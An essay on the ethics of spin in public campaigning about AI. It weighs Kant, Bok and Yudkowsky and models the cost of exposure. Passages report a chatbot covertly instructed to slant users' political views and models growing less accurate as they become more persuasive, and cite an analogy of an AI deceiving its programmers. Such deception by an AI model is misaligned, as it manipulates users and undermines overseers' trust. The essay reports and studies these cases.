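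Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, so his objection to deceit applies even when nobody discovers it. In 1785 he gave the example of a man who borrows money with a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to this treatment because he doesn't know about it. A listener who doesn't know that an account of AI is selective is in a similar position. She had no chance to decide whether to support the campaign on the basis of a full account, even if she might have supported it anyway.

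Moore mentions a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some doctors feared, without good evidence, that the news would lead to suicide. They meant well, but a patient who doesn't know she is dying can't decide how to spend her last months. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why good intentions aren't enough. Even if a deceived friend gets what he wants, he couldn't have gotten it if his goals had differed from the deceiver's.

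People's goals for AI differ. A woman whose son has a fatal disease might accept more risk from AI than a campaigner would, for a faster cure. If the campaigner plays down the possible cures to keep her support, he has made that choice for her. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's view as "epistemic paternalism", meaning that it lets experts manage what the public knows for the public's own good.

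Kant is hard to cite against spin, though, because his students' notes record him allowing a man to pack his luggage so that onlookers wrongly conclude he is going on a journey. A publicist who uses only true statements could claim to be doing the same thing. But a public speaker asks people to rely on what he says, and the man packing his luggage made no such request of the onlookers.

Kant argued in 1797 that we may not lie even to a murderer who asks where our friend is hiding. Almost nobody agrees, and a defender of spin can reply that if saving one life justifies a lie, saving eight billion must justify a slanted leaflet. But the murderer has no claim to help with his crime. The public has done nothing wrong and is itself in danger, so deceiving it is more like lying to the friend.

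Even the lie to the murderer has a practical difficulty. Laboratorium's *How Not to Lie* (2001) imagines the Gestapo asking whether anyone is hiding in your house. Saying no will send them away only if they think you wouldn't lie even to save a life. Otherwise, they will search the house.

This is a serious problem for AI campaigners, who say the stakes are the highest in history. If they also let it be known that high stakes justify spin, they give the public a reason to doubt what they say about AI. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* makes a similar point. A priest who reports one murderer's confession might save a life, but if murderers expected priests to do this, they wouldn't confess, and priests would have nothing to report. A campaigner could try to keep her policy secret, but movements have to discuss their methods, and outsiders can read those discussions, as they can the Extropians'.

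### The publicity test

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposes a procedure for someone tempted to deceive. They should first look for a truthful alternative. If there isn't one, they should weigh the moral reasons on each side, and then ask what a public of reasonable people, including some who see the matter from the position of the deceived, would say about their excuse.

Persuaders could openly explain some of their choices about what to emphasize or leave out. A campaigner could tell parents, "We talked about chatbots first because we thought you'd care most about your children." But she could hardly tell them, "We left out the experts' odds because they would have calmed you down." An executive would have the same trouble saying, "We blamed regulators because it made you impatient, though most of the delay comes from clinical trials."

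Moore doesn't mention Bok, but he makes a similar objection to well-leading, which can't work if the speaker tells the audience about it. That isn't quite enough to condemn it. Police can't announce where an unmarked car is parked, but voters can still debate whether to allow unmarked cars. Voters might likewise agree that officials ordering an evacuation should say "The hurricane will hit tonight" without giving the odds, since the officials face an emergency and have a legal responsibility and good forecasts.

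It is hard to imagine the public giving the same permission to AI campaigners and AI companies, who are self-appointed and disagree with one another. Voters would have to authorise both groups to mislead them in opposite directions.

A speaker can still easily cheat on this test by imagining a reasonable person who agrees with her and would forgive her. She would learn more by showing the leaflet and the facts she left out to someone who opposes her policy. He doesn't have to like it, but she should be able to answer his objections without changing the subject.

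### Consent to a risk everyone bears

An AI catastrophe would reach people who never used AI and had no say in building it. A company that exposes them to that risk seems to need some kind of public permission, and permission means little if the company hid the danger. The same argument applies to people campaigning for a halt to AI. A halt might lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, so the people who might die waiting for a cure deserve a fair account too. The Plan expressed the hope of keeping the Singularity out of public debate, which would have denied everyone that choice.

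A campaigner's best reply is that the companies never asked the public for permission, and that her spin only stops them from imposing a risk. But stopping a decision made without the public's consent doesn't entitle her to obtain another by misleading people. Parents who thought they were voting for safer chatbots, for example, haven't agreed to an indefinite halt.

Elections are full of spin, yet few people think every elected government is illegitimate. So consent must be a matter of degree, and the argument from consent doesn't rule out every slanted advertisement. We tolerate such advertisements partly because voters can change their minds at the next election. With superintelligence, the higher stakes are a reason for more honesty, because voters may not be able to reverse a mistake, whether it is building superintelligence or refusing to build it when somebody less careful then builds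 it first.

Experts sometimes ask the public to judge them by results instead of explanations. Moore cites an economist who thinks clients get worse returns when they make fund managers explain their strategy, because the managers then do whatever sounds sensible to the client. Investors can check their returns each year, but nobody can wait to see whether a prediction of extinction comes true, so the public can judge it only by the reasons given for it.

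Those reasons may also improve if outsiders can see them. During the AIDS epidemic, activists challenged how researchers ran clinical trials, and Moore uses their work to argue that outside criticism can lead to better science. Most citizens don't have time to examine the reasons themselves, so they rely on journalists, elected representatives or groups like the activists to do it for them. If a campaigner gives those people a spun account too, the public has nobody left to consult.

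### Counting the cost of exposure

Someone who cares only about results can ignore everything so far except the damage done when spin comes to light. Let *g* be the extra gain from a spun message over an honest one if nobody exposes it, *L* the loss if somebody does, and *p* the probability of exposure. The expected value of spinning is then:

> (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group would gain 10,000 supporters by spinning its case if it isn't exposed, and lose 40,000 if it is. If the group puts the chance of exposure at 10%, its expected gain is 9,000 minus 4,000, or 5,000 supporters. Spin would gain supporters on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%.

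The group has left out everyone else who campaigns on AI. When a newspaper reveals the spin, readers who can't tell one safety organisation from another will trust all of them less. Suppose twenty other organisations lose 3,000 supporters each. The total loss is then 100,000.

| | The group alone | Including other advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain if nobody finds out | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss if somebody does | 40,000 | 100,000 |
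| Expected result at a 10% chance of exposure | +5,000 | −1,000 |
| Spin pays if the chance of exposure is below | 20% | about 9% |

So the group benefits on average while the movement as a whole loses. Repetition increases the risk, because a group that spins ten messages, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, has about a 65% chance of being exposed at least once.

Raising the stakes doesn't change whether spin helps or hurts. If gaining a supporter reduces the risk of catastrophe, losing one increases it. If supporters matter a thousand times more, the +5,000 becomes worth 5 million, but the −1,000 also becomes worth −1 million. High stakes can make the wrong done to listeners look small by comparison, but they aren't evidence that spin helps, which defenders of spin usually take for granted.

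Different assumptions can change the result. If the group would lose only 5,000 supporters and nobody else would lose any, spin would be worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure was below two-thirds. Voters who already expect politicians to spin may barely react when they catch one doing it. A group that expects catastrophe within two years may care little about its reputation in ten years. But it will still want people to believe its next warning, and such forecasts have been wrong before, as Yudkowsky's was in 1996.

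Schneider's experience suggests that the loss can be large and long-lasting. Seven years after the interview, he was still having to defend a few sentences about a conflict between honesty and effectiveness. If a movement had actually adopted a policy of spin, its opponents would have much better material to use against it.

### People who do the sum badly

The calculation also depends on who does it. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that people kept advising him to lie about the Singularity to win more supporters, because it was "the rational thing to do, for the greater good". By then he thought they had "no idea of the risks". He objected that people who reach this conclusion have probably miscalculated, not that lying is wrong whatever the consequences.

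In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people who seize power often sincerely believe they are doing it for everyone, then use it for themselves. He suggests that our ancestors gained from this pattern, so we evolved brains that make self-serving acts seem noble, which he calls "corrupted hardware". Believing that cheating would help the tribe is therefore weak evidence that it would, since people with such brains would believe it either way.

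He therefore recommends keeping the rule even when breaking it seems best. He is still reasoning from consequences, but about which rules are safe for humans to follow. He adds that creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm of benefiting themselves, would need the opposite rule. Without it, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky compares deceiving yourself for a good cause to buying a lottery ticket. Some tickets win, but nobody can justifiably claim to know which. He also thinks some kinds of act usually go well but occasionally cause a disaster that the person never considered. In the sum above, *L* would leave out the loss from such a disaster.

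Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a careful person can allow for her bias and recalculate, because she would be using the same brain. He compares her to an unfinished AI that has decided to deceive its programmers. The programmers would want it to shut down at once, without reconsidering whether deceiving them was a good idea, because the decision itself suggests that something has gone wrong.

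His most useful observation is that when people revise their ethics, they always seem to become more lenient. If they were calculating impartially, some should find that they had been too lenient before. Anyone can apply this to a campaign by asking whether concern about the stakes has ever led the campaigners to add a caveat.

Yudkowsky doesn't measure how often people miscalculate, and his story about power applies more to staging a coup than to writing a leaflet. Spin does bring its user donations, attention and the pleasure of winning, though. The argument could also cast doubt on the campaigner's belief that AI is dangerous, since she reached it with the same brain. She can answer that other people have checked that belief, while she usually plans her spin among friends.

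Yudkowsky doesn't treat the rule as absolute either. In 1944, saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry to destroy Germany's supply of heavy water, which it needed for atomic research. A watchman had caught them on board and let them stay because they said they were fleeing the Gestapo. The saboteurs didn't warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky writes that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he "can't say a word against it".

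His history may be the best evidence for his argument. In 2000 he wanted to build a self-improving AI quickly and quietly, but the institute he founded now campaigns for a halt. If he had kept the public calm and the politicians away, and the AI had worked, he would have brought about what he now fears most.

### Lies that need protection

*Dark Side Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that deception can also spread, because facts are so closely connected that a liar has to keep lying to protect the first lie. A creationist who denies human evolution, for example, has to deny evolution in general and then misdescribe what scientists mean by a theory, and he ends up attacking the rules of evidence that could have corrected him.

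A campaigner who said that all experts expect extinction might have to defend the claim by dismissing surveys of experts, then surveys in general, and eventually anyone who asked for a probability. An executive who blamed regulators for every delay might end up treating all safety testing as obstruction.

But Yudkowsky's own example shows that some lies easily go undetected. He imagined telling a geologist that a pebble from a driveway came from a beach, and suspected that an expert could tell the difference. A geologist wrote to say that most driveway pebbles *do* come from beaches. One commenter also objected that marketers knowingly deceive people without becoming confused themselves.

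Skilful spin stays close to the truth, so it needs much less protection than a lie, but the group must still defend the impression it has created. If its support depends on people not hearing that many researchers put the risk at 5% or less, members who mention the figure become a nuisance. They may learn to keep quiet, and newer members may never hear it. By then the group has misled itself, which *Ethical Injunctions* treats as worse than lying to others, because people who don't know the truth can't even guess how much harm their mistake will do.

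### Whether spin persuades more

All of this assumes that spin persuades more people than an honest message would. If it doesn't, *g* is zero and there is nothing to weigh against the risk. The experiments on balanced messages suggest that candour sometimes reduces agreement. Research on chatbots adds some evidence about both visible and hidden influence.

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Others used the normal chatbot and then had one conversation in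 which it openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect on that question. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. When asked, the people in that conversation said they could tell the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it persuaded many of them anyway.

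The twentyfold difference in effect can't be attributed to openness alone. Four in ten people in the covert group never received the message because the subject didn't come up. When it did, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The covert message's estimated effect doubled when they allowed for people who never received it, but was still about a fifth as large as the open conversation's.

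A side experiment suggests that the amount of conversation mattered more than the secrecy. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to favour social media with some people and to be balanced with others. The hidden slant moved opinion about half as much as the open conversation about basic income, and over half of that effect remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can persuade people who are already discussing the subject.

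People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, even though nobody had told them about its instructions. Some of the damage from *L* can apparently begin before anyone is caught.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes the open kind of persuasion work. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Of eight strategies, giving people facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

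This is encouraging for anyone who prefers to give reasons. But the researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants responded to what looked like evidence, and they couldn't check much of it in a conversation of about nine minutes. The study suggests that anyone who rewards persuasion alone, whether in training a model or choosing among twenty headlines, should expect accuracy to suffer unless somebody checks it separately. It doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

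These findings apply only partly to public campaigns. A chatbot can answer each person's objections, which a poster can't, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it. Participants in both studies were also paid, whereas voters can switch off a campaign advertisement. The findings are most relevant to face-to-face canvassing, where volunteers can give evidence and respond to doubts.

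The covert chatbot is also a poor model for hidden payments to influencers. The chatbot could mention its subject only in passing, while an influencer can devote a whole video to China or extinction and post another the next day. Her followers chose to listen to her and may have trusted her for years. Paying influencers covertly could therefore be much more effective than the experiment suggests, and exposure could do the influencer more harm.

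Neither experiment compared an honest message about AI with a spun one. A campaign that already tests its wording could do this fairly cheaply by giving each version to half its volunteers, telling everyone afterwards what the spun version left out, and asking both groups whether they would believe the campaign next time.
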